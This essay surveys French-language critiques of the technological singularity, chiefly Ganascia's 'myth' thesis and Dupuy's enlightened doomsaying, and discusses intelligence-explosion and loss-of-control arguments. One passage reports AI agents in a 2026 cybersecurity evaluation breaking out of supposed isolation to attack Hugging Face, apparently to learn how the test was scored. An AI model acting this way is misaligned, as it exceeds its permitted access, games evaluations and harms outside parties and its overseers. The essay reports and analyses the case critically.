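# French-language critiques of the technological singularity: Ganascia, Dupuy and others

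## What the singularity is and how the idea reached France

The technological singularity is a predicted moment when machine intelligence passes human intelligence and change becomes too fast for people to foresee or control. The American mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge and the American inventor Ray Kurzweil made the forecast famous. From the 2000s on, several French-speaking authors objected to it. The two best known are the computer scientist Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, who calls the singularity a myth, and the philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy, who is more troubled by our failure to believe in the catastrophes we can foresee. The forecasters' claims differed, so these objections are hard to judge without knowing what each forecaster claimed.

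### Good, Vinge and Kurzweil

The oldest version of the idea is a short argument that the British statistician I. J. Good published in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). If a machine far outdid any human at every intellectual activity, it would also be better at designing machines. It could then design a better machine than people can, and its successor could do the same. Good called this process an "intelligence explosion". He argued that the first such machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build it before the year 2000.

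That date was wrong, but the error does not refute the argument. The argument is more vulnerable in its assumption that each machine will improve on its predecessor by enough to keep the series going. Suppose the first redesign adds 10 points of ability, the next 5, the next 2.5, and so on, because each design problem is harder than the last. The total gain then never exceeds 20 points, however many generations follow. Whether self-improvement leads to an explosion therefore depends on whether the gains shrink and, if so, how quickly.

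*The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), an essay written for a NASA-sponsored symposium, gave the event a nearer date. It opens by predicting that "within thirty years" people will have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era will end shortly after. Because AI enthusiasts had already been making such promises for thirty years, Vinge also gave specific years, writing that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. The thirty years ended in 2023, but the range runs to the end of 2030, so it is too early to call the forecast a failure. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that the singularity had begun.

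Vinge listed four routes to superhuman intelligence: computers that "wake up", large networks that wake up together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. He argued that this would be a break in history by comparing it with evolution. Natural selection tests solutions by letting animals live or die. Humans can test them thousands of times faster by imagining "what if", and a machine that did the same at much higher speed would leave humans about as far behind as humans have left other animals. Our models of the future would stop working beyond that point, hence the word "singularity". Vinge also thought that no government could prevent it, because each step brings such a great military and economic advantage that a country banning the research only ensures that someone else gets there first.

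Vinge's essay describes one way his forecast could fail. If single neurons do far more computing than most researchers assumed, the hardware of the early 1990s might have fallen short of the brain by a factor of ten billion. In that case, he expected that hardware progress would flatten in the early 2000s and the runaway would never start.

Most French critics have Kurzweil's version of the singularity in mind. Kurzweil, who was known for developing reading machines for the blind and music synthesizers, published *The Singularity Is Near* in 2005. Its central claim is a "law of accelerating returns", which holds that the products of an evolutionary process, including technology, improve exponentially because each stage supplies the tools for the next. Kurzweil used this law to predict human-level AI by 2029 and the singularity by 2045, and repeated both dates in 2024. Kurzweil also expects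 mind uploading, in which the pattern of a person's brain is copied into a computer so that the person continues without a body. Dorthe (2019), in *Malédiction des objets absents*, a thesis based on years of fieldwork among French transhumanists, traces this hope to a view of the human being as essentially a consciousness, or even just the product of neural connections. In this view, it matters little whether the connections are in a skull or a computer.

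The three versions are in tension. Kurzweil predicts the future by extending a smooth curve past the arrival of superhuman machines, the point where Vinge thought prediction must stop. An objection to Kurzweil's curves may therefore leave Good's argument unaffected.

### Moore's law

Much of the confidence in these dates comes from Moore's law. In 1965 Gordon Moore, then head of research at Fairchild Semiconductor and later a founder of Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year. Dorthe points out that Moore had only a handful of examples and expected the trend to hold for about ten more years. In 1975 Moore revised the rate to a doubling every two years, now the usual form of the law.

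At that rate, a chip goes through ten doublings in twenty years, a gain of about a thousandfold (2¹⁰ = 1,024). Forty years give about a millionfold gain. With Moore's original yearly doubling, the millionfold gain would take only twenty years. A forecast several decades ahead therefore depends heavily on the doubling time and on whether the doubling continues.

Why the trend lasted so long is disputed. Dorthe relies on an inquiry by the philosopher Sacha Loeve, who argued that Moore's law was never a law of nature, and that chip-makers helped make it true by writing it into shared plans and spending heavily to keep to them. Kurzweil answers that the trend does not depend on any one technology. He points out that transistors replaced vacuum tubes and integrated circuits replaced single transistors, and he expects something else to come next. That is a fair reply about computing power, but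 it leaves open how much intelligence a given amount of computing power produces. Vinge already expected the software to be tricky, with many false starts.

### Four ideas that are easy to run together

French critics often attack the singularity, artificial general intelligence (AGI), superintelligence and transhumanism together, but these are distinct ideas. AGI is an AI that can do any intellectual task a human can. Superintelligence is an AI far better than the best humans in nearly every field. Someone may expect AGI but doubt that superintelligence will follow, or expect superintelligence to arrive slowly enough for societies to adapt, which would hardly be a singularity.

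Transhumanism is a movement to overcome human limits such as ageing and death through technology, so unlike the idea of the singularity, it rests on a view about what people should want. Someone can support transhumanism and still be critical of the singularity. Marc Roux, the president of the French transhumanist association, campaigns for longer lives and greater human capacities, but Dorthe quotes Roux complaining that Kurzweil's followers speak with near-messianic certainty and ignore serious scientific criticism. In a December 2016 email, Roux added that a singularity in the fairly near future would be bad because human brains and customs were not ready for it.

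So proof that nothing special will happen in 2045 would not weaken Roux's position, and an ethical case against extending human life would not affect Good's argument.

### The arrival in France

The hope of remaking the human body reached France before the fear of machines smarter than their makers. Dorthe dates the first French group with transhumanist themes to 2001. The group, Les Mutants, anonymously published a provocative manifesto and was mostly interested in biotechnology. Its members declared themselves opponents of the "technocrats in silicon". About 200 people subscribed to its mailing list, and perhaps ten were active. The group withdrew in 2007.

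An American government report had much more influence. In 2002 the National Science Foundation and the Department of Commerce published *Converging Technologies for Improving Human Performance*, which Mihail Roco and William Sims Bainbridge edited from a December 2001 workshop. It popularised the idea of NBIC convergence, the merging of nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of atoms and molecules), biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science. Over more than 400 pages, 79 contributors discussed a complete understanding of the brain, tiny robots that extend life, direct links between brains and machines, and driverless combat vehicles. They asked the US government to make improving human performance a national research priority. Dorthe counted 359 uses of "could" and 225 of "potential", which suggests that much of the report is conjecture.

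A European Union report of 2004 responded to the American report by keeping the idea of convergence but replacing individual performance with solidarity, justice and sustainable development. In France, philosophers of science such as Bernadette Bensaude-Vincent studied nanotechnology and saw the American report as something between science fiction and propaganda, though it did affect how states organise research. Dupuy also wrote about nanotechnology. The activist collective Pièces et Main d'Œuvre attacked the whole programme and in 2008 listed, with some alarm, the articles on cyborgs and robot rights that had begun to appear in *Le Monde*.

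This was only partly a debate about the singularity. The 2002 report cites Kurzweil some fifteen times, mostly on links between brains and machines, but never uses the word "transhumanism", and Kurzweil's 2005 book never uses the label "NBIC". French readers tended to treat the two American programmes as one. The French translation of Kurzweil's book, published in 2007 as *Humanité 2.0*, caused another confusion with its subtitle, "la bible du changement" ("the bible of change"). Dorthe notes that the French publisher added the subtitle, which has no counterpart in the original, and that the philosopher Jean-Michel Besnier nonetheless took it as a sign of the religiosity behind such promises. The subtitle is poor evidence for a religious reading of Kurzweil, though there may be better evidence, since he admits to some common ground with traditional religions.

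The French transhumanist association, Association française transhumaniste – Technoprog, officially formed on 8 February 2010. Dorthe joined that year, openly as a researcher, and received membership number 10. By 2017 the association had just over a hundred members. Its statement of purpose refers to NBIC convergence but not to Moore's law or exponential growth. Members treated Kurzweil's singularity as one theory of the future among others. Some were enthusiastic about it, some dismissed it as science fiction, and many were indifferent.

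A far larger audience met these ideas through Laurent Alexandre, a surgeon and entrepreneur who rejects the transhumanist label. Alexandre's *La mort de la mort* (2011) announced a technological "tsunami" in medicine, used the acronym NBIC 142 times and attributed the idea of the singularity to "certain futurologists". Alexandre's 2012 Paris talk had drawn more than 1.3 million views online by 2018. The main subject was still death and how to postpone it.

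Attention shifted towards AI itself around 2014. That year the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, about how humans might lose control of machines far more capable than themselves, and the physicist Stephen Hawking warned that full AI could end the human race. The entrepreneurs Elon Musk and Bill Gates voiced similar fears. In November 2014 the French association helped bring TransVision, an international transhumanist conference, to Paris.

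*Les stratégies industrielles de la singularité* (2015), published on the blog Opinions Libres by the French technology consultant Olivier Ezratty, again pairs the singularity with transhumanism, which it presents as its complement. The essay calls the forecast a mixture of foresight, science and economic fiction, and allows that it may be a fantasy. Ezratty's concern is that research on AI, robots and genomes would destroy jobs and shift wealth long before 2040, with effects people would feel within ten years. American companies and agencies were paying for most of this research, while French politicians worried about the fate of a video website. Ezratty called the singularity a central political question and asked for ambitious long-term industrial projects, European ones where possible, and for looser rules on research.

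Opinions Libres lists projects from the 2014 intake of Singularity University, the Californian institute that Kurzweil co-founded, including a cheap landmine detector and a kit to convert ordinary cars into hybrids. Ezratty found the projects useful but thought they had little to do with the singularity. One consultant's blog can't represent French opinion, but it shows that by 2015 a reader could doubt the prophecy and still draw large conclusions from it for industrial policy.

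Dorthe, who observed the same debate from inside the movement, was unimpressed by it. Universities held a conference on transhumanism nearly every term and the press ran the same headlines year after year, yet journalists kept saying that nobody was talking about the subject. The few dozen committed activists were rarely invited. Supporters and opponents mostly took exponential progress for granted and argued over whether to welcome it or stop it, and few people asked whether the promises were sound. Dorthe knew the activists far better than the general public, and a researcher who joins an association may grow fond of it, so the complaint about the critics calls for some caution. It is still useful to ask whether the critics discussed below question the promises themselves.

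Ganascia is a computer scientist who wrote doctoral theses on knowledge-based systems and machine learning. He became a professor at the Pierre and Marie Curie University in Paris, now part of Sorbonne University, and from 2016 chaired the ethics committee of the CNRS, France's national research organisation. His main books are *L'âme-machine* (1990), on what AI can and cannot tell us about thought, and *Le mythe de la singularité* (2017), which challenges the premise of the singularity.

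Dupuy trained as an engineer at the École polytechnique and the École des mines, then turned to philosophy and taught at the École polytechnique and Stanford University. His best-known books relevant to the singularity are *Aux origines des sciences cognitives* (1994), a history of the attempt to explain the mind as a machine, and *Pour un catastrophisme éclairé* (2002), on how to act when facing a disaster that people know about but do not believe in.

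## Ganascia's case that the singularity is a myth

Ganascia's *Le mythe de la singularité* (2017), whose subtitle asks whether we should fear artificial intelligence, argues that we should worry less about the machines than about the people who own them. The argument has five premises, most of which Ganascia repeated in later articles and interviews. First, exponential trends in hardware don't last forever and can't support a forecast of a sudden break. Second, more computing power is not the same as more intelligence. Third, machines that learn still have no will. Fourth, the singularity has the form of a religious myth. Fifth, the companies that warn of the danger gain power by doing so.

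Only the premises about hardware, intelligence and will are relevant to whether the forecast is true. The myth and the companies' motives might explain why people believe the forecast, but they could do so even if it turned out right. La Vie des idées (2018), an online journal, nonetheless credited Ganascia early on with disposing of the fear that AI would escape human control.

### A smooth curve and a sudden break

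Moore's law must end at some point, since the components on a chip can't shrink for ever. Ganascia also objects to the logic of the singularity. Believers count on Moore's law continuing without interruption and then predict an interruption in history, which seems inconsistent. Leroux and Larivée (2025) restate this objection in *Les promesses de la singularité technologique*, an article that builds on his book.

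This contradiction is weaker than it looks, because a smooth law can lead to a break. Suppose a quantity grows hyperbolically, as 1/(T − t), where t is the time in years and T is a fixed date. The quantity is 1 a year before T, 10 a tenth of a year before T, and 100 a hundredth of a year before T, and it has no finite value at T. Exponential growth is finite at every date, so the objection does apply to anyone who derives the break from Moore's law alone. But even exponential growth can have abrupt effects if it crosses an important threshold, such as the one that would set off Good's intelligence explosion.

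The more important question is whether fast growth would last. The American philosopher David Thorstad argues against this much more fully than Ganascia does. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human general intelligence, which Ganascia does not, and doubts only the intelligence explosion that is supposed to follow. In one of Bostrom's models of such growth, machine intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level in 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months.

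Thorstad's first reason for doubt is that such an unusual claim needs unusually strong evidence. A famous 1960 model extrapolated the hyperbolic growth of world population to an infinite number of people by 2026. Growth slowed instead, and the United Nations projection Thorstad cites shows the population levelling off at around 11 billion by 2100.

Good ideas also become harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States; by the 2000s, it produced less than one. Moore's law held between 1971 and 2014 only because the industry kept adding people and money as the productivity of chip research fell eighteenfold. Thorstad argues that machine researchers would face the same difficulty, because it comes from the problems themselves.

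Bottlenecks are a further obstacle. If a fraction p of a process runs s times faster and the rest runs at the old speed, the whole runs faster by a factor of 1/((1 − p) + p/s). If p is nine-tenths, the whole runs less than ten times faster, however large s becomes. Thorstad adds physical limits such as heat and the size of atoms, and points out that in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs, exponential increases in computing power brought roughly linear gains in performance.

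The philosopher David Chalmers had argued, on the contrary, that a more intelligent designer should produce a proportionally more intelligent machine. His evidence was that Alan Turing was only somewhat more able than other people, yet he designed a computer while they designed nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that this is one observation from the earliest days of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made, so it can't show that the same rate of return would hold through many rounds of self-improvement.

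The best evidence of acceleration so far calls for similar caution. In November 2026 the independent evaluator METR, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the speed-up likely came from AI helping with the research. This is an early stage of the loop Good described, and it shows that the growing difficulty of research had not yet cancelled out AI's help, but not how long the speed-up will last. Ganascia is still right that nobody can extend a hardware trend without limit, but he now also has to account for growth from AI-assisted research.

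### Computing power and intelligence

On the second premise, Leroux and Larivée cite Ganascia for the view that a machine generates no knowledge and only processes what people already know. For example, a program that detects cancer on an X-ray draws on medical knowledge that humans have passed to it. Leroux and Larivée add that more computing power makes this processing more efficient but gives it no new property, and that AI therefore can't make scientific progress by itself.

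Thorstad's figures support a moderate version of this. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose about 33 million-fold, from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, and hardly anyone would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. But even if intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power, the gains can add up to a great deal over enough years.

The strong version, in which more power brings nothing new, fits badly with Ganascia's account of the field. In his article in the UNESCO Courier's *Artificial Intelligence* (2018), he credits the revival of AI since 2010 to more powerful machines, which could learn from enormous quantities of data. In Visionary Marketing's *AGI (General Artificial Intelligence), Myth or Reality?* (October 2024), he marvelled that a few probabilities could reproduce linguistic abilities that people had attributed to grammar, syntax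 and vocabulary.

In the Courier article, Ganascia also recalls the conjecture that launched AI in 1956, that people can describe every cognitive function, including scientific discovery and artistic creativity, precisely enough for a computer to reproduce it. He writes that more than sixty years of work have neither disproved this nor irrefutably proved it. He also dismisses the idea of an artificial being that competes with humans as, at least for now, a product of imagination. The two claims are compatible, but if the conjecture is still open, Ganascia cannot set a fixed limit on what machines can do.

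In November 2026 an AI-assisted proof settled the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. No existing body of human knowledge contained that proof, so the claim that AI only processes what people already know is no longer tenable. Leroux and Larivée could defend the claim by stressing the words "by itself", since a human, Bernhard Riemann, posed the question, but that would leave very little of the original claim.

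Ganascia gave another version of his argument in the 2024 interview. He accepted that machines may come to outdo us at each separate cognitive ability, but maintained that they still wouldn't be more intelligent than us, because they have no consciousness. The proof doesn't affect this version, and no theorem could, because it is a view about what the word "intelligent" should mean. For the same reason, it does little to counter the forecast, since Good's machine only has to be better than people at designing machines, whether or not we call that skill intelligence.

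### Machines without a will

Most of Ganascia's reassurance rests on the third premise. He argues in the Courier that machines have only technological autonomy, meaning that a chain of material causes runs from taking in information to making a decision. In his view, machines have no moral autonomy or will and "remain subjugated to the objectives that we have assigned to them", so they pose no existential threat.

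In a 2024 interview, Ganascia cited Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century philosopher who built a mechanical calculator. Pascal wrote that the effects of his machine came closer to thought than anything animals do, but that nothing in them justified attributing a will to it, as we do to animals. Ganascia thinks the same is true of today's computers. When the interviewer objected that a machine might reprogram itself, he replied that machine learning already does this, and that it doesn't mean the machine wants anything. He compared a machine with desires to a driverless car that refuses to take you to the beach because there is too much sand, and drops you at a cinema with a clean car park instead. He said such a machine would be a disaster, but that fortunately it doesn't exist.

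This was also his reply to *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, the open letter of March 2023 whose signatories included Elon Musk and the Canadian AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. The letter asked whether we should develop "non-human minds" that might one day outnumber and replace us. Ganascia answered that in all his years working on AI he had never seen a non-human mind. He also appealed to the psychologist Howard Gardner, who holds that there are many kinds of intelligence, and argued that since intelligence varies from person to person, it can't be general. This does little to support his case, because even if there are many kinds, a machine could still surpass people in each of them, as Ganascia had just allowed. He also remarked that Vinge's date of 2023 had passed, though the range Vinge gave has not yet ended.

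Even if machines have no will, they can still be dangerous, because a system can do harm by pursuing a goal that someone gave it. Without wanting anything, Ganascia's car would avoid the beach just the same if its makers had told it to keep itself clean. The makers might not foresee this, since, as Ganascia notes in the same interview, citing Turing, a program of a few lines can behave in ways its author can't anticipate.

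Something of this kind happened in July 2026, when OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), found that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be to learn how the evaluation was scored. None of this requires consciousness, so it doesn't contradict Ganascia's view that machines have none. But he also said in a 2024 interview that we needn't worry about a machine taking us somewhere we hadn't imagined and that didn't match its objective, which now looks complacent. His insistence in the same interview that machines must always remain under human control now looks more justified.

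Ganascia might answer that people built the agents and ran the test, so the danger came from humans. That is a reasonable view of who is to blame, but the letter's concern was that people would lose control of what they had built, which can happen even when it is clear who is at fault.

The break-in is poor evidence for a singularity, because it didn't require anything close to a superintelligence. This may be why some experts were unmoved. Michael I. Jordan, an American pioneer of machine learning who now works at the French research institute Inria, gave an interview to the newspaper *Libération* that autumn. Cerf (2026), in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, records him calling superintelligence a science-fiction term, though not an absurd one.

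### The religious form of the story

The blurb of Ganascia's *Le mythe de la singularité* calls the singularity a new millenarianism, a belief that a total transformation of the world is close. In *Is our human authenticity under threat from artificial intelligence?*, a La Réserve Magazine interview about the book, Ganascia rejects the idea that machines will suddenly seize power, calling it the ancestral myth of the creature that turns against its creator. In the Courier, he mentions the golem, the artificial being of Jewish folklore.

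He also compares the singularity to gnosticism, a family of religious movements from the first centuries AD. Gnostics typically taught that a lesser, flawed god had made the material world, that a divine spark was trapped in the human body, and that special knowledge (*gnosis* in Greek) could free it. The resemblance is clearest in mind uploading, where technical knowledge is supposed to free people from their bodies. Ganascia mocked this hope in a novel he wrote under the name Gabriel Naëj. In it, a mother arranges to have her consciousness downloaded into a robot after her death, and her son is dismayed to find that she has chosen the most beautiful body available, that of a sex robot.

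*Is transhumanism a form of gnosis?* tests the comparison against the philosopher Hans Jonas's definition of gnosis, noting that critics often call transhumanists gnostics without explaining why. It examines the two ideas that seem most gnostic, the rejection of the body and the singularity, and concludes that transhumanism recalls religion but is hard to describe as a gnosis. It suggests a link instead with Joachim of Fiore, a twelfth-century abbot who divided history into three ages and expected the last, the age of the Spirit, to come within history. That seems a better match for Kurzweil, who wants to transform the world rather than escape it.

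Even if the singularity story matched a myth perfectly, the match would only help explain the story's appeal. A flood warning can resemble the story of Noah and still be accurate. The resemblance is still a good reason to check whether someone's confidence exceeds the evidence, and opponents of AI are not the only people who point it out. Fortune (2024) reports that Arthur Mensch, the head of the French AI company Mistral, called technology leaders' fascination with machines that surpass humans "very religious".

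### The arsonist firefighters

Ganascia compares people who build AI and warn the public about it to a *pompier pyromane*, a firefighter who starts fires. Leroux and Larivée list the explanations he considers for this behavior: a taste for excess, free publicity, and political gains for the large technology companies. By 2024 he was criticizing individuals by name. "Sam Altman, in fact, is the danger!" he said, and accused the head of OpenAI of hiding his intentions behind a smokescreen. Of Musk's plan to strengthen our brains with implants, he said that Musk would then decide what was in our heads, which would be the worst dictatorship ever imagined. In a more measured interview in La Réserve Magazine, he contrasts democratic states, which have territories and strict rules, with the digital world, which gives enormous power to forces that answer to nobody.

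This is a plausible account of power, and it doesn't depend on the other premises. But it doesn't show that the warnings are false, because people can have selfish reasons for saying true things. Ganascia's own image of the arsonist firefighter works against him, because an arsonist who raises the alarm is reporting a real fire.

Leroux and Larivée unintentionally provide a good example. In 2022 the head of Nvidia announced that Moore's law was over, and within days the head of Intel announced that it was alive and well. Both were presenting new chips, and each man's statement suited his company. Leroux and Larivée ask whom to believe and say it is hard to tell. But counting transistors would show who was right, regardless of either man's motives.

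Self-interest could also lead companies to play down the risks of AI, since a company that sells it, as Mensch's does, may prefer its customers to think it harmless. Bengio, who signed the 2023 letter, is a university researcher, and Ganascia attributes Bengio's views on machine consciousness to a misunderstanding rather than to self-interest. Laurence Devillers, an AI professor at Sorbonne University, still gives the marketing explanation in DirectIndustry's *The Talk About Superintelligence Is Just Big Tech Marketing* (2025).

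The 2026 evidence supports Ganascia most on the question of power. Anthropic redacted most of the material that METR had found most informative about the speed of Anthropic's research, saying it could help other developers go faster. That may be a good reason, but people must still rely on the company for much of what they know about a process that could affect everyone, which would be a problem whether or not a singularity is coming.

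### Harder lines than Ganascia's

Leroux and Larivée, of the University of Montreal, go further and argue that the singularity isn't a scientific idea. They draw on Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science, who held that science advances when unsolved puzzles pile up and force researchers to replace their basic framework, or paradigm. Machines that could eventually answer every question would end this process. But an intelligence explosion doesn't require machines that can answer everything, and machines might go through paradigm changes of their own.

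Leroux and Larivée's appeal to Karl Popper is more promising. Popper held that a scientific theory must be open to refutation, and they complain that the singularity comes in so many forms and with so many dates that nothing could refute it. This is true of the loosest versions, but not of those put forward by Good, Vinge and Kurzweil, who all gave dates that events could prove wrong.

The last standard, disinterestedness, comes from the sociologist Robert Merton and means that scientists should seek knowledge, not personal reward. Leroux and Larivée use it to strengthen the point about companies' motives. They add that companies lose nothing by a false alarm, because most people will be relieved if the singularity never comes, as they were after the year 2000 bug. The example is awkward because the bug was a real fault that programmers spent years repairing.

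The anti-technology collective Pièces et main d'œuvre makes a very different complaint. *Le Jean-Gabriel illustré*, a pamphlet published on its website in about 2022, consists largely of insults, some of them about Ganascia's bow ties. Its anonymous author describes going from bookshop to bookshop to order Ganascia's books, but finishes the pamphlet before reading any of them, and so does not challenge his premises. The pamphlet instead attacks his position in public life. It describes him as a lukewarm member of the technocracy who adjusts to his surroundings like a thermometer, and dismisses his work as "critique d'accompagnement", criticism that goes along with what it criticises.

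Ganascia believes that a few companies are gathering a dangerous amount of power, and he told La Réserve Magazine that AI could produce terrifying societies if people use it badly. In these interviews, he mostly recommends vigilance, ethical reflection and confidence that we remain free to choose. Someone who shares his view of the danger could reasonably ask for more.

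## Dupuy on catastrophe and on the mind as a machine

Ganascia thinks that people fear machines too readily, whereas Dupuy has spent much of his career on the opposite failing, that people learn a disaster is coming and carry on as if they hadn't. In *Pour un catastrophisme éclairé* (2002) he proposed a remedy, enlightened doomsaying, in which people treat a catastrophe as part of a fixed future in order to prevent it. In his work on cybernetics, Dupuy makes an independent argument that the wish to remake human beings rests on a mistaken picture of the mind.

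### Knowing without believing

Dupuy's main target was the precautionary principle, which France was preparing to write into its constitution in 2004. The principle is usually taken to mean that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to put off protective measures. In *Enlightened Doomsaying and the Concern for the Future*, Dupuy replies that uncertainty was never the main obstacle. Scientists had been warning about global warming for more than 25 years. Their forecasts for 2100 ranged from two to six degrees Celsius, but half of that spread came from not knowing how far people would cut emissions. Dupuy argues that it would be absurd to say we fail to act because we don't know how we will act. He also cites Primo Levi, who asked why many European Jews refused to believe in the extermination even on the platform at Auschwitz. Levi answered with an old German adage that things that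 are not morally possible cannot exist.

In *The Ethics of Technology before the Apocalypse*, Dupuy (2005) turns to the German philosopher Günther Anders for an explanation. Anders held that we can make things whose effects we cannot imagine. In one of his fables, a woman on a high tower watches a truck hit her son, both of them looking as small as toys from that height. She refuses to go down because at street level what she saw would be real.

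Dupuy also objects that the principle is still a form of cost-benefit analysis. In *Les rêves de la raison*, Dupuy (2004) says that a risk requires a harm, a likelihood, and a population whose losses measure the harm. When American officials promised that nanotechnology would change civilisation, nobody could specify any of these. A French ministry brochure nonetheless told the public that the advantages far outweighed the drawbacks. Dupuy also noticed that the first risk in every official report was falling behind other countries, which shut off discussion from the start.

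This is a little unfair to the precautionary principle, whose purpose is to let governments act before they are sure. Disbelief is also only one possible reason for inaction. A country may fully believe in climate change and still prefer that others pay for emissions cuts.

Dupuy (2022), in *Ce ne sera pas un bang, mais un long gémissement*, describes a case in which disbelief is reasonable, using a parable from the mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot. A sailor crosses a body of water in thick fog, in a region of many ponds, some lakes and a few oceans. The longer he sails without seeing land, the more likely it is that he is on an ocean, so the further away he should expect the shore to be. With one typical distribution of sizes, the expected remaining journey always equals the journey so far, so after ten days he expects ten more. He is most confident that land is far off just before he sees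 it. Dupuy thinks that speculators in a bubble and believers in technology are in the same position. If so, their evidence misleads them, and a more vivid prophecy would not correct the error.

### The prophet who must be wrong

The philosopher Hans Jonas wrote that people prophesy doom to prevent it, so it is unjust to mock them when it doesn't arrive: "To have been wrong may have been their merit." The year 2000 bug is a good example, since programmers repaired the fault before the predicted disaster could happen.

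In *Les paradoxes de la prophétie de malheur* (2020), Dupuy treats Jonas's remark as a problem of consistency. Suppose everyone believes a prophet who claims to announce the one future that will happen. If he announces disaster, people prevent it, and if he announces safety, they relax and disaster comes, so he is wrong either way. A true prophecy would have to be what mathematicians call a fixed point. If R(x) is what people bring about when they hear forecast x, the prophet needs an x for which R(x) = x. Here R(disaster) = safety and R(safety) = disaster, so no fixed point exists.

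Ordinary warnings avoid the problem. Bison Futé, the French traffic service, tells drivers how bad the roads will be if they don't change their plans. If they change them and the roads stay clear, the forecast was not false, because it was conditional. Dupuy accepts this. In the everyday view, time branches like a tree, and a disaster that people have prevented is a branch they did not take. He wants something stronger because he thinks people will not take a disaster seriously as long as it is only one branch among several. But the programmers who fixed the year 2000 bug acted on a conditional warning, so such a warning can be enough.

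Dupuy's model of a better warning is Anders's retelling of the story of Noah. Tired of being ignored, Noah dresses in mourning and tells a crowd that many people have died. They ask who died, and he says they did. They ask when, and he says tomorrow. That evening a carpenter comes to help build the ark so that Noah's warning "may become false".

Dupuy takes from this story what he calls projected time (*temps du projet*), in which the future is as fixed as the past, and present actions both respond to that future and bring it about. The French five-year plans are a peaceful example he gives. The planners looked for a picture of the future attractive enough for people to want and credible enough for them to expect. Everyone then took it as a fixed point of reference and, by acting on it, helped make it real.

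A disaster is much harder to fit into this scheme, as Dupuy acknowledges. If the future is fixed, anything that never happens was never possible. So if Noah's neighbours prevent the flood, it was never possible and they had no reason to work. Dupuy's solution is to put both the disaster and its absence into the fixed future, giving the disaster as small a weight as possible. He calls this indeterminacy, and elsewhere distinguishes it from uncertainty, which is a gap in our knowledge rather than a feature of the world. In his view, the weight is not a probability either, because probabilities apply to alternatives joined by "or", while a fixed future joins the disaster and its absence by "and".

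Dupuy illustrates the idea with Philip K. Dick's story *The Minority Report*, in which three seers predict crimes. When they disagree, the majority view becomes the official forecast and the dissenting view stays attached to it. He suggests that a good prophecy of doom would announce a happy outcome with the disaster attached in the same way.

### Deterrence as the test

Nuclear deterrence is Dupuy's main evidence that such a future can work. Under mutually assured destruction, each side leaves its own people exposed, so neither dares to strike first. Dupuy recounts how President Clinton tried in 2000 to reassure Vladimir Putin that a planned American missile shield would stop missiles from rogue states but not Russia's.

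The doctrine has a well-known weakness: once an enemy has struck, retaliation can no longer deter the attack, so the enemy has little reason to believe the threat. The philosophers Gregory Kavka and David Lewis answered that the weapons deter by existing, whatever anyone intends, because a crisis might escalate out of control. The strategist Bernard Brodie added in 1973 that deterrence works partly because people fear that it may fail. Dupuy therefore argues that nuclear war is kept from happening because it hangs over both sides like a fate.

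The close calls matter for the same reason. Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary under Kennedy and Johnson, concluded from them that the world had been lucky. Dupuy replies that they may also have protected us from complacency, and that both answers are right. He describes his shock on realising that his daughter had flown from Rio to Paris the day before the same flight disappeared at sea. Planes land safely every day, but this safe landing brought a disaster to mind.

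Dupuy's account is coherent if we treat his small weight as a probability. Suppose that when the prophet announces a chance p of disaster, people react so strongly that the real chance falls to 1 − 99p, or to zero once p is above 1/99. A forecast of no danger then makes disaster certain, and a forecast of 2 per cent removes the danger, so both are wrong. But if he announces 1 per cent, the real chance is 1 per cent, and the forecast is both true and useful. This solves Jonas's paradox without a loop in time. Dupuy rejects this reading, but he doesn't explain how people should use a weight that isn't a probability, for example to decide how much danger to accept.

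Small dangers also add up. If thirty close calls each carried a 1 per cent chance of nuclear war, the chance that at least one would have led to it was 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26 per cent. If peace depends on regular close calls, the total danger can't stay tiny. The Cold War is weak evidence for the theory, because we would have seen no nuclear war whether deterrence worked or we were lucky.

The method makes more sense as an exercise in looking back on a disaster as if it had already happened. Noah's carpenter must think that the flood can still be averted, or he wouldn't offer to help. *L'Horloge de la fin du monde* (Defilippi, 2021) proposes the Doomsday Clock as a concrete case of enlightened doomsaying. The clock shows how close humanity is to destroying itself, but its hands sometimes move back, which suits a possible disaster better than a fixed one.

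In France, the *collapsologues*, writers who predict the collapse of industrial civilisation, adopted Jonas's defence of the prophet of doom. One of them, the former environment minister Yves Cochet, wrote in 2019 that collapse was certain by about 2030 and that people could change its course only marginally. Dupuy thinks their cause is just, but that such statements spread panic and discourage action. He cites the philosopher Karl Jaspers, who warned that people help to bring war about when they are certain it will come, and drift into it through carelessness when they are certain of peace.

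Dupuy also objects that these writers attribute to him a view he calls absurd, that holding a catastrophe to be certain gives the best chance of avoiding it. He uses "certain" to describe what we know, and "necessary" to describe a future that people agree to treat as fixed while knowing that it depends on them. The distinction is real, but it is hard to convey in a public warning, and the subtitle of his own 2002 book, *Quand l'impossible est certain* ("When the impossible is certain"), uses the word "certain".

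### You are only a machine

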